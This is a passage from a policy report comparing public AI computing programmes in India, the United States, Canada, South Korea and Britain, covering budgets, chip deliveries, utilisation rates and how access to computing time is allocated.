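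Demand has been much stronger where the state offers more. By April 2025 the government had received 506 proposals from teams that wanted to build foundation models. It reportedly covers all the computing for these models. By August 2026, well over a year after the portal opened, it had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute. The comparison is rough, because proposals take little effort to write and the teams also hoped for prestige and official backing. But it fits the British experience, where free machines have long queues.

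Cost can also explain why some allocated chips sit idle, since a company may win approval and then find that it can't pay its share. Some idle time is harmless, because research teams don't train models constantly and may leave reserved chips unused while they prepare data.

Many Indian companies may also have little need for training chips at any price, because they can build products on existing models. Start-ups, researchers and cloud providers told Business Standard in 2026 that cheap computing is important but unlikely to close India's AI gap on its own. The available figures can't show how many more users an 80% subsidy would attract. The government could find out by raising the subsidy for one group of users and counting the applications.

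Utilisation also depends heavily on a few developers of large models. Sarvam's 4,096 chips equal more than half the 7,418 in use in early 2026. When a training run of that size ends, thousands of chips become free at once, and it would take hundreds of ordinary projects to use them.

### The government's answer: buy the hours in advance

Abhishek Singh, a senior official at MeitY, said in March 2026 that India could need up to 200,000 chips as millions more people use AI (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*). He may be right in the long run, because running AI services for a large population takes a lot of computing. But his forecast covers the whole country's use of AI, and most of those services will run on chips that companies rent or buy without a subsidy.

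Meanwhile, the ministry is changing the scheme to protect the cloud companies. In its latest tender, for 10,000 chips, the state will buy five years of computing time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply, officials told Business Standard. They expect the guaranteed income to help the companies attract investors. The EU is making the same bet with its gigafactories, but it buys only a share of each site's time, whereas India would buy five years of time on chips that may go unused.

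This could be expensive. Ten thousand chips running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. These would cost about ₹5,000 crore at the average tender price of ₹115 an hour, which is more than the mission's compute budget. At the current on-demand price of a B200, they would cost about ₹14,100 crore, more than the budget of the whole mission. The state should get a lower price for such a long commitment, and it can recover part of the cost from users. But it has already allocated some of the compute budget to subsidies, and the remaining ₹3,240 crore or so would cover the purchase only at ₹74 an hour or less.

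The government would also take over from the companies the risk that chips sit idle. Until now it has paid nothing for unused chips. Under the new terms it would pay for five years of a chip's time even if nobody applied to use it, and the price would look worse each year as newer chips came out. The change makes sense only if the government also makes it easier or cheaper for users to apply, because guaranteed payments to the companies don't help a start-up that can't afford its share of the cost.

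The ministry also plans to encourage the companies to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The industry asked for this, and an official told Business Standard it would keep the companies profitable until Indian demand picks up. This is a sensible use of idle chips, but it makes the official count an even weaker measure of the chips available to IndiaAI's users. A company that earns more from a foreign customer has little reason to reserve chips for those users, and the government could still count a chip as onboarded when a firm abroad has rented it for the year.

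## The United States: pooled and donated capacity

India's government pays for a chip only while someone rents it. The US government pays even less for most of the computing in its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), because federal agencies lend machines and companies donate the rest. By September 2026, NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects. Congress gave it $30 million that year, but the experts who designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

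In October 2025 the Energy Department agreed with NVIDIA, AMD and Oracle to build AI supercomputers at two of its national laboratories. These would be far larger than anything in NAIRR, but the department did not announce how much time on them outside researchers would get.

### How the pilot works

President Biden ordered the NAIRR pilot on 30 October 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched it in January 2024 as a "proof of concept", with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners (NSF's launch announcement). By 2026 the pilot had 13 partner agencies and 28 outside partners.

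Researchers and teachers based in the United States apply through a single portal, and NSF matches each approved project to a resource. Because each partner offers what it has, one team may get time on a university supercomputer while another gets credits for a commercial cloud or a company's language models.

Much of the federal contribution is data and expertise rather than computing time. NSF's list of contributions includes datasets from NASA, the latest farm census from the Department of Agriculture, and expertise in testing AI from the standards agency NIST. The computing time comes mainly from the Energy Department and from university centres that NSF already funded. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department run a secure branch of the pilot for sensitive data such as medical records.

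The number of projects has grown steadily. The NAIRR Pilot announced its first 35 projects in 2024. After one year it had approved 350 projects in 42 states, out of more than 600 requests, according to the pilot's slides. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and in September 2026 NSF reported over 800 projects. Britain's Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, although a project can be anything from a week's experiment to a large training run.

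### What the companies give

NVIDIA and Microsoft made the largest pledges that have a dollar value. NVIDIA promised $30 million, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Smaller pledges from Datavant, Vocareum, OpenAI and others bring the total to about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft account for 87%.

Other partners pledged computing resources in units that can't be added to these dollar amounts. The cloud company Voltage Park offered one million hours on H100 chips, which NSF welcomed as a significant addition. Isambard-AI could supply that many GPU-hours in under eight days. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offered 100,000 GPU-hours. The chip maker Cerebras offered "up to four exaflops", but the list has no duration for it, so the gift could be small or very large.

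Even the dollar figures are uncertain, because donors value their credits at their own prices. Microsoft's $20 million would buy 12.5 million H100 hours at India's tender price of about $1.60 an hour, but only 5 million at $4 an hour. A company can therefore make a gift look larger by charging more, and the gift costs it little if the chips would otherwise be idle.

Donors also decide who can use their gifts. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Groq, which makes chips for running models, offered its service to up to ten teams. OpenAI reserved up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities. These choices are reasonable, and the safety credits support work that companies may neglect, but none of these gifts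 can supply a biologist who needs 500 H100s for a month.

This may explain why a fifth of the resources that partners offered were not in use in the pilot's first year, although about 250 requests had not been approved. The NAIRR Pilot's slides put the share of partner resources "engaged and being utilized" at 80%. Some of the unapproved requests were probably weak or still under review, and others may have needed something that no donor had offered. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported unmet demand at the start of the pilot too. Reviewers had judged 50 projects worth supporting, but NSF's director said there were not enough resources for all of them.

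### How much computing was in the pool

The best estimate of the pilot's size comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2024 CSET looked up the hardware of the six federally funded systems in the pool and calculated a total of 3.77 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, or about 5,000 H100s. That count implies the slower, plug-in card version of the H100. The pool equals about 3,800 of the faster version.

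The pilot's total capacity was therefore nearly as large as Isambard-AI's, but researchers could use only a small part of it. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made up 87.5% of the total and was due to close in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. The other five systems together had the computing power of roughly 600 H100s. The machines were also used for other science, so NAIRR's projects got only a fraction of their time.

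CSET measured that slice by multiplying each system's speed by the hours NSF had granted on it. The total was 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of what the six systems could do in a year. That equals about 1.2 million H100-hours, or nine days of Isambard-AI. The estimate omits 750,000 hours that NSF had not yet assigned to a particular system. Voltage Park later donated a million hours, nearly as much as CSET's entire estimate.

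Since then, more companies have joined the pool, and DeltaAI, a newer cluster at the University of Illinois, now serves some NAIRR projects. But NSF still lists contributions one by one, and adding them up would include time on Summit, a machine that was due to close two years ago.

### The $2.6 billion plan and what arrived

NAIRR was first planned on a much larger scale. In a 2020 law, Congress called for a task force of government, university and industry experts to study a national research resource and draw up a plan. The plan, published in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion on computing, data and other resources. New systems would be added every two years so that the resource always had some recent hardware. A separate organisation would run the resource for $55–65 million a year.

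| | Task force plan, 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total public money | $2.6bn over six years, or about $433m a year | $30m in fiscal 2026 |
| Computing, data and other resources | $2.25bn to acquire them | Existing federal machines, plus donations that include $57m in dollar-valued pledges |
| Organisation that runs NAIRR | $55–65m a year | $7m a year |

The $30 million figure comes from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, a summary of the spending law that Congress passed in January 2026. If Congress had given as much in each of the three budget years since the launch, the pilot's cash and dollar-valued pledges would total about $147 million, roughly a ninth of the $1.3 billion that the task force thought necessary for three years.

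This comparison leaves out the federal machine time, but including it would change little. At the Indian tender price, the 1.2 million H100-hours that CSET counted in 2024 would be worth about $2 million. Even if later grants of time were ten times as large, the pilot would remain far below the plan.

The plan's $2.6 billion budget is an imperfect yardstick because the task force set it before the rise in chip spending that followed ChatGPT. The same sum would now buy a much smaller share of the world's computing. Chips have also become cheaper per operation, so researchers can do more with each dollar even though they have fallen further behind the companies.

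### Speed and low cost

The strongest argument for the pilot is how quickly it started. NSF launched it less than three months after the President's order and made the first project awards within the year. Isambard-AI took 22 months from the government's award to its formal launch, and Europe's gigafactories will take nearly three years at best. NSF could move fast because the machines already existed and their owners had agreed to share them.

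It also costs taxpayers little. NSF reaches researchers in every state for $30 million a year, well below the £36 million that the British government put into the Cambridge upgrade. The donors pay for the chips and bear the loss in value as the chips age.

Low cost may also have protected the programme, because cancelling it would have saved little money and upset its industry partners and its users in all 50 states. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and his administration's AI Action Plan supported it. In Britain, by contrast, a new government shelved £1.3 billion of planned supercomputers within a month of taking office.

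NAIRR also gives researchers things that a state-owned supercomputer could not provide, including unusual hardware from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova and access to commercial models whose makers do not sell copies. Some projects need these resources. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to show that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while their output still looked normal. Researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used it to train a pest-identification model on a dataset of 134 million images and descriptions.

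NSF argues that the partnership does what neither companies nor the government could do alone. That is plausible for small and medium-sized projects, but less convincing for research that needs thousands of chips at once, because no donor has offered that many to a single team. CSET found that the entire 2024 allocation, if given to a single project, might have trained one model the size of GPT-3.5.

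The donors benefit as well. Students who learn on NVIDIA's software or Microsoft's cloud are likely to keep using them, so companies have a commercial reason to donate while AI is growing and the market for their products is open. That reason could weaken if chips become scarce or budgets tighten. NSF lists the commitments as made during the pilot phase, and nothing obliges the partners to repeat them.

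### An operations centre without a budget for chips

NSF began looking for an operator for a permanent version of the pilot four months before the pilot was due to end in January 2026. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids by 4 February 2026. On 1 September NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won and would run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin.

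The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will run the portal, coordinate the contributors, train and support users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a lasting service. It will not buy computers. The money cannot pay for infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for bids.

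The NSF award secures five years of staff and software for NAIRR, but the computing itself still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute each year. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) and others were therefore too generous in taking the award to mean that the infrastructure was staying. The staff and software are still worth having, because researchers lose time when every provider has its own rules and accounts. The Texas centre's director, Dan Stanzione, expects the NSF-funded Leadership-Class Computing Facility being built there to supply large-scale computing to NAIRR's users. If it does, this government-funded machine will be the most dependable part of the brokered scheme.

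NSF has also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which states, universities, companies and charities would pool computing for local researchers (NSF's release of August 2026). The sum is nearly three times the budget of the operations centre, which is to coordinate with the hubs. The hubs were at the first stage of delivery: NSF had announced the money but had not yet chosen any hubs.

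For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked for about $4.0 billion for NSF, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress had approved for 2026 (ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*). Congress had rejected a nearly identical cut the year before and may well do so again. In September the House passed only a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December, according to a headline on ExecutiveGov. NSF can hardly promise researchers computing for the following year while it does not know whether its budget will be halved.

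### A law that would authorise no money

The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it was ready for floor votes. It did not pass before that Congress ended. House members reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and it has 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) shows no vote by the full House between then and early September. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate bill would require NSF to set up NAIRR within a year of the bill becoming law, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

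The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved, tells NSF's director to establish NAIRR only if the director first judges the pilot successful. It authorises no sum of money. NSF would look for partners to supply "in-kind contributions", and other agencies could provide resources "as practicable and appropriate". Users might have to pay for computing beyond a free tier, whose size would depend on the money Congress provided.

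Even so, the bill would improve on the present arrangement. It would require plans to phase out resources that are no longer available, and annual public reports on NAIRR's performance and resources, which should show whether Summit is still in the pool. But the committee did not fix the central weakness, which is that a permanent NAIRR could still have nothing to distribute if its partners gave nothing.

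The condition that the pilot be "successful" also leaves much to judgement. NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 proposed to study either what lessons from the pilot could help design the full resource or what early breakthroughs had come from it. Neither study would show how many hours the projects received, how much of the donated computing went unused, or whether researchers could have done the work without it.

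### The Energy Department's own machines

The Energy Department has long owned some of the world's fastest supercomputers and given outside scientists time on them. It now wants to build AI systems much faster than its usual purchasing allows, and has turned to companies for capital.

The department announced two sets of machines in October 2025. NVIDIA and Oracle would help build Solstice and Equinox at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. AMD would lead a $1 billion partnership for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, using public and private money.

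| Machine | Accelerators promised | Date promised | Who pays and who owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | First half of 2026 | Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle; split not announced |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | None given | Partnership with industry investment; split not announced |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, no number given | Early 2026 | Companies supply machines and capital, the laboratory hosts them, both use them |
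| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, no number given | Delivery 2028, users 2029 | Part of the $1bn partnership; HPE builds it for the laboratory |

Solstice would be far larger than any public system described so far. If its chips match the GB200, it would equal about 344,000 H100s on EuroHPC's index, more than the first-phase minimum for all seven European gigafactories together. The department put the combined capacity of Solstice and Equinox at 2,200 AI exaflops, or 20 petaflops per chip, which is NVIDIA's rate for sparse 4-bit numbers. In the sparse 8-bit format that Britain uses for Isambard-AI, the two would supply about 1,100 exaflops, still more than two and a half times the UK's whole target for 2030.

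These announcements give the public much less information about delivery, because they are evidence of agreements between the department and its suppliers, not of working machines. The promised dates for Equinox and Lux have passed. Discovery is not due until 2028, and Solstice had no public date.

The White House asked for money for such machines after announcing them. Its fiscal 2027 request included $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the budget summary *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. The seven may be the four machines above plus Tara, Minerva and Janus, three smaller NVIDIA systems that Argonne announced at the same time. APS News (2026) reported that the administration wanted to draw $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing from an infrastructure law passed under Biden. If this is the same money, the machines depend on Congress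 letting the department repurpose it.

$1.2 billion would not be enough to buy the machines. EuroHPC's budget for the IT4LIA supercomputer in Bologna is about €36,000 per accelerator. At that price, Solstice alone would cost about €3.6 billion. Private partners would have to pay for most of it, and they will expect most of the computing time in return.

How public these machines are will depend on how much computing time the companies keep. An Energy Department official told Reuters in 2025 that both sides would share the computing on Lux, but did not give proportions. Even a tenth of Solstice would equal some 34,000 H100s, almost seven times CSET's estimate for the entire NAIRR pool, so the public could gain a great deal from a small share. But the department could also host 100,000 chips on federal land, with federal help for power and permits, and receive less computing than the headline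 suggests. A published contract with a minimum number of public hours would show how much the public is guaranteed.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a month after the department announced the machines, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. It gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The department could meet that deadline with machines its laboratories already had, so meeting it would not show whether Solstice and Lux deliver what was promised.

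NSF joined the Genesis Mission in July 2026, and Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR Operations Center, describes the centre as "specifically aligned" with it. University researchers could benefit if this gives them access to the Energy Department's new machines. But NAIRR accepts projects from almost any field, as well as from teachers, while the mission concentrates on problems the government has selected, such as energy and national security. A historian or a researcher who studies bias in chatbots therefore has a better chance with NAIRR, the smaller programme.

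The administration is concentrating its money in the same way. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported the pledge in July, along with a warning from the White House's senior science adviser that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Researchers may therefore find it easier to get chips but harder to pay the people who use them, and a university team whose grant has ended can do little with computing time.

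### New York and California

New York and California have started their own schemes. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities funded by the state and private donors, opened its first cluster in 2024 with fewer than 200 H100 chips, under 4% of the number in Isambard-AI. California passed a law in September 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. If the legislature provides the money, a consortium must propose a design by 1 January 2027. CalCompute has delivered no computing so far.

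## Canada and South Korea: paying users' bills and buying chips in bulk

Canada repays companies part of what they spend on cloud computing, much as India does. South Korea buys thousands of chips at once and has cloud companies run them. By October 2026 South Korea had 13,100 of these chips in service. By the end of November Canada had promised to help 89 companies with their bills, but it had not named a builder for its public supercomputer.

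### Canada's C$2 billion

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. The federal industry department, ISED, split the money into three strands in its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*: up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data centres, and up to C$300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of smaller firms' computing bills. The table lists the two main parts of the first strand separately.

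| Programme | Promised | Awarded by late November 2026 | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300m, raised to C$1bn in 2026 | Over C$118m to 89 firms | Firms use existing clouds; hours not reported |
| Private data centres | Up to C$700m | Up to C$240m to Cohere | Not confirmed |
| New public supercomputer | Up to C$890m | No winner announced | None |
| Expansion of existing public systems | Up to C$200m | C$85m | Not reported |

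The two public items add up to more than C$1 billion, evidently because the supercomputer also draws on the 2025 budget.

### Sixteen months to process one call

The Access Fund is the only Canadian strand that has reached many users, and it has done so slowly. ISED took applications from 25 June to 31 July 2025. Government of Canada (2026) announced the first awards, C$66 million for 44 projects, on 12 May 2026, more than nine months after the deadline. Riehl (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*, reported for the technology news site BetaKit that another C$52 million for 45 companies followed on 26 November.

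The delay came from choosing among applicants, not from a lack of demand or money. Riehl writes that requests vastly exceeded the original C$300 million. Sixteen months after the call closed, the government had committed less than 40% of that sum. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* lists what officials weigh for each proposal, including market potential, management, finances and benefits to Canada. Officials then balance the winners by region, ownership and size. Every Canadian applicant goes through something closer to an investment review, whereas India's portal approves small requests automatically.

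The government also pays out committed money only after a company has signed an agreement, bought the computing and claimed its costs, which it can do over as long as three years. If the government covers two-thirds of each bill, C$118 million supports about C$177 million of computing. At C$4 per chip-hour, that would buy about 44 million chip-hours, slightly less than Isambard-AI could supply in one year.

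In the first round, the fund paid two-thirds of the bill for Canadian computing services and half for foreign ones. The new round, for health and life sciences, raises the Canadian rate to 80%, so a firm with a C$1 million bill for Canadian services pays C$200,000 instead of C$333,000. Strong demand in the first round is some further evidence that users' 60% share of the cost holds back demand in India.

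Canadian start-ups have trouble finding chips to rent, which limits what the subsidy can do. India's programme has not faced this problem. Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, quotes Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab as saying, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price." Data-centre developers prefer large foreign customers with strong credit. In such a tight market, a larger subsidy mostly helps one buyer outbid another, and part of the money ends up in higher prices. It adds chips only if providers expect the subsidy to last long enough to make building more capacity worthwhile.

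### Canada's data centres and supercomputer

The C$700 million strand is meant to add those chips. Its first award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. According to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*, a public statement on the project, Cohere will receive up to C$240 million towards costs of C$725 million and will be an anchor tenant at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The American cloud company CoreWeave is its partner there. A federal official told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the government had received assurances that the site would open that year. Neither the award nor the assurances establish how many chips are working.

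Canada has only called for bids for its public supercomputer. ISED opened the call on 15 April 2026, about two years after the budget that first funded the machine, and closed it on 1 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, puts the funding at up to C$890 million over seven fiscal years. If a winner is chosen in early 2027 and the project moves at the pace of Isambard-AI, the machine could open around the end of 2028.

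Researchers benefit sooner from the C$200 million promised for existing systems. Lockwood's *Canadian sovereign AI* records a C$85 million award for 2025 to 2027 to the Digital Research Alliance, a national organisation whose computers ISED proposed to expand. This is less than half of what was promised, even though ISED created the budget line to meet immediate needs.

The government promised much more in its November 2026 budget. It wants to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing by guaranteeing purchases or backing private projects, much like the EU's plan for its gigafactories, but it was still working out the method. Scott cites an estimate that the whole country now has 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity. At the density of NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site, 500 megawatts would hold 200,000 Rubin chips, equal to about 1.45 million H100s. That is more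 than twice the full-scale minimum for all seven gigafactories. Sean Mullin, who helped to design the 2024 strategy, considers the target reasonable because 500 megawatts may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

### South Korea: 13,100 chips in service, 260,000 in the headline

In October 2025 the South Korean government said it would pursue 260,000 GPUs, 50,000 for the state and 210,000 for private companies. A year later Choi Hyung-du, an opposition member of the National Assembly's science committee, obtained documents with the details for the annual parliamentary audit. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (Han, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on the documents, gives the most complete account of delivery for any country's programme.

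| Purchase | Chips | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 supplementary budget | 13,100 | In service; about 10,000 for government-chosen users |
| 2026 budget | 9,704 | Contracted 24 June; 2,608 delivered by 8 October; none in service |
| Sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 | Under construction |
| Government plan for 2027 | 10,000 | In the proposed budget |
| Private companies' plans | 210,000 | Announced by the companies |

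No contract with the state backs the private 81% of the headline total. The science ministry told Choi that it had added up the companies' announcements of 60,000 chips for Naver and 50,000 each for SK Telecom, Hyundai and Samsung. SK Telecom plans to begin service in stages from 2029, and Hyundai has yet to settle its plan. NVIDIA has said it will give South Korea priority for 260,000 chips by 2030, but the government has set a date only for its own 50,000, which it wants by 2028.

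The ministry says it has "secured" about 35,000 of those, counting chips when it signs a contract or places an order. The actual number on that basis is about 32,000. The other 3,000 come from converting undelivered newer chips into equivalents of NVIDIA's B200. If the conversion applies only to the 2,016 Rubins on order, each counts as roughly two and a half B200s. At that rate, another 10,000 Rubins in 2027 would take the official total to about 60,000. The conversion is defensible, but the government originally promised a number of chips, and it could pass that target with some 42,000 actual chips.

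Reported spending has also outpaced delivery in South Korea. The 2026 agreement with Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the Elice Group is worth 2.08 trillion won, or about $1.5 billion. By the end of August the ministry had reported 80% of that year's budget as spent. It had paid the companies half the price in advance, and its agency NIPA was holding much of the rest. By 8 October the companies had received 27% of the chips, and Samsung SDS had received none. The last deliveries are due in February 2027.

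South Korea's agreement works out at about $160,000 per chip, nearly four times the estimated price for IT4LIA, the EU machine in Bologna. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the South Korean agreement covers installation and support for operations, and a fifth of its chips are Rubins. Even so, it is not obvious that buying in bulk got South Korea a discount.

### Half-used chips and a shortage of engineers

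The government moved quickly on the first purchase, taking about six months from contract to allocation. Universities, research institutes and companies received the first chips in February 2026, national AI projects received theirs in April, and the teams building a national model in August. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports 10,104 chips across 215 projects, most of them B200s.

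Average utilisation was 26.8% in March and 51.5% in September. The headline "half unused" is accurate but harsh, because the ministry says even experienced users reach only 50–60% and new users need time to prepare data and software. The chips are also modern. If a B200 performs about as well as the GB200 on EuroHPC's index, these 10,104 chips at half load do roughly two and a half times as much work as Isambard-AI could at full load.

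A smaller scheme, in which the government rents chips from private clouds, has a weaker record. Nam and Han (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, report that 443 of the 620 chips allocated in 2025 ran below 50% utilisation, as did 350 of 478 in 2026. The ministry had no explanation yet and did not say how it calculates utilisation, so it is unclear how comparable these figures are with those for the purchased chips.

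Nam and Han consider a lack of skilled staff a possible cause. Large training jobs need engineers who can split a model across many chips and keep them all in use, and small firms and university laboratories often have none. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 South Korean AI businesses, respondents rated the difficulty caused by staff shortages at 4.25 on a five-point scale, and that caused by computing shortages at 3.62. The survey is old for this field, and demand for chips has grown since, but the staff shortage may help explain why free or cheap chips can sit idle.

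South Korean chips take even longer to put into use. The government allocated 201 domestically designed accelerators to users in 2025, and only 26 had begun running a live service. Most of the others were still at earlier stages, such as converting or optimising users' models. Britain's next AIRR machine, which will include new British chips, may face the same delay.

### The contest for a national model

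The government also uses its chips as prizes. In June 2025 it started a contest to build a South Korean foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

Naver Cloud and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NC, were eliminated in January 2026. The ministry then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, and eliminated it on 18 August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model had scored 47 on a widely used index of AI performance, while the three remaining teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, scored 37, 35 and 31. But benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. Motif asked for the detailed scores and filed an objection. In October the same three teams were still in the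 contest.

The surviving teams were to get about 1,000 B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first. Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, quotes an official who valued this at 40 billion won per team for six months. That implies 1,000 chips for each team at about $7 per chip per hour, because a shared pool would cost an implausible $20.

Elimination affected the losers very differently. The ministry offered Motif no special support and said it could apply to other programmes, so Motif could lose access to the contest's chips despite having the highest-scoring model. Naver Cloud was also eliminated, but the government picked it in June to host part of the 2026 purchase, and in September its consortium won a separate state project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity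 AI model project* (2026).

The contest also left chips idle. Before August, the model teams had not used 2,232 chips that the ministry had set aside for them, more than a fifth of the government's allocation. The ministry reassigned these to companies and researchers. The correction was sensible, and a programme with fixed grants might not have made it, but it came six months after the first users had received their chips.

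The government plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, but it no longer expects the contest to produce a frontier model. It has proposed a separate 4.7 trillion won programme that would start in March 2027. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for the 10,000 Rubins, and participating companies would have to match the state's investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Some experts doubt that South Korea needs both programmes (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The finalists do not know whether they will still receive all the support they were promised.

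### Speed and ownership

South Korea funded chips in a 2025 budget, and users had them working by February 2026. Canada took about two years from its 2024 budget to make the first award from its Access Fund, although the fund relies on existing clouds and needs no construction. Paying users' bills is therefore not always faster than buying machines. South Korea placed one large order and then distributed the chips, while Canada examined each company before paying for anything. South Korea's second purchase is slower, partly because the newest chips are in short supply, and NIPA will not decide how to distribute those chips until 2027.

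Canada will own no hardware when the Access Fund's agreements end. The lasting gains would be stronger companies and perhaps more Canadian data centres, if the 80% rate leads providers to build them. The equipment under the Cohere award will also be privately owned. The supercomputer must be Canadian-owned, but the call is open to universities and non-profit organisations, so one of them may own it rather than the government.

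South Korea has paid for physical chips, but cloud companies install and run them, and the government's share excludes about 3,000 of the first 13,100. The audit figures do not show who legally owns the other 10,000 or so. For now the government can decide who uses them, as it did when it took 2,232 back from the model teams. How long it keeps that right depends on its agreements with the cloud companies.

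## Who gets access, and how the hours are shared out

Britain, the EU and the United States give most of their users free computing time, and India sells it at a discount. The programmes differ more in how long applicants wait and how many hours they receive. A start-up in the EU can get 5,000 GPU-hours in two working days, while a British one waits about a month for 10,000. A few national projects receive ten million hours or more.

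### Applying in Britain

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) runs most of the routes to the AIRR. Its route for beginners, Gateway, is open to researchers in universities, companies and other British organisations. Each project gets 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith to use within three months. Applicants upload a short case explaining what is new in their use of AI, what they will produce and which government priorities they support. One member of staff reads it. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives a target of access within a month of applying.

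UKRI tightened the rules as Isambard-AI filled up. In November 2025 it mainly checked that a Gateway project was in scope and would benefit from the AIRR. It now awards hours every fortnight, but only as many as are free given current usage. Staff sort applications into three tiers, favour people who have never used the AIRR, and draw lots when hours run short. Applicants who miss out have to apply again.

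Small and medium-sized firms can ask for 20,000 hours through a separate route, Rapid Access. Larger projects must wait for a call with a deadline. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, from a total of up to 8 million. Project leaders from universities had to be lecturers or more senior staff.

UKRI has applicants review up to five rival proposals each and rejects anyone who misses the review deadline. It assigns proposals so that reviewers' scores cannot affect the ranking of their own applications, to remove the temptation to mark rivals down. It funds the best proposals and uses a partial lottery to choose among those of similar quality. The call closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August.

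The scoring criteria were fit with government priorities, ambition, need for more computing, and ethics. They did not include value per GPU-hour, so a team asking for 1.4 million hours did not have to show that its work was worth 28 times as much as a 50,000-hour project. Reviewers may take size into account anyway. But the choice between large and small projects matters, because 8 million hours can support 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

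Companies must spend some of their own money to receive free hours. Under the government's subsidy rules, computing can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's industrial research, or 45% if the work is closer to a finished product. A small firm that receives hours worth £700,000 must spend at least £300,000 on a research project, or about £856,000 on a development project. This is a lighter burden than in India, where users pay 60% of the computing bill, because a British firm can count money it spends on its own software development and staff training.

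Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million venture fund, offers start-ups up to 1 million hours each. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* limits the offer to a "small number" of strategically significant companies, which the fund assesses on relevance to national capability, growth plans, technical quality and need for computing. Companies do not have to sell the state a stake to receive the hours. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names six start-ups that received computing at the launch and a seventh, Callosum, that received the fund's first equity investment.

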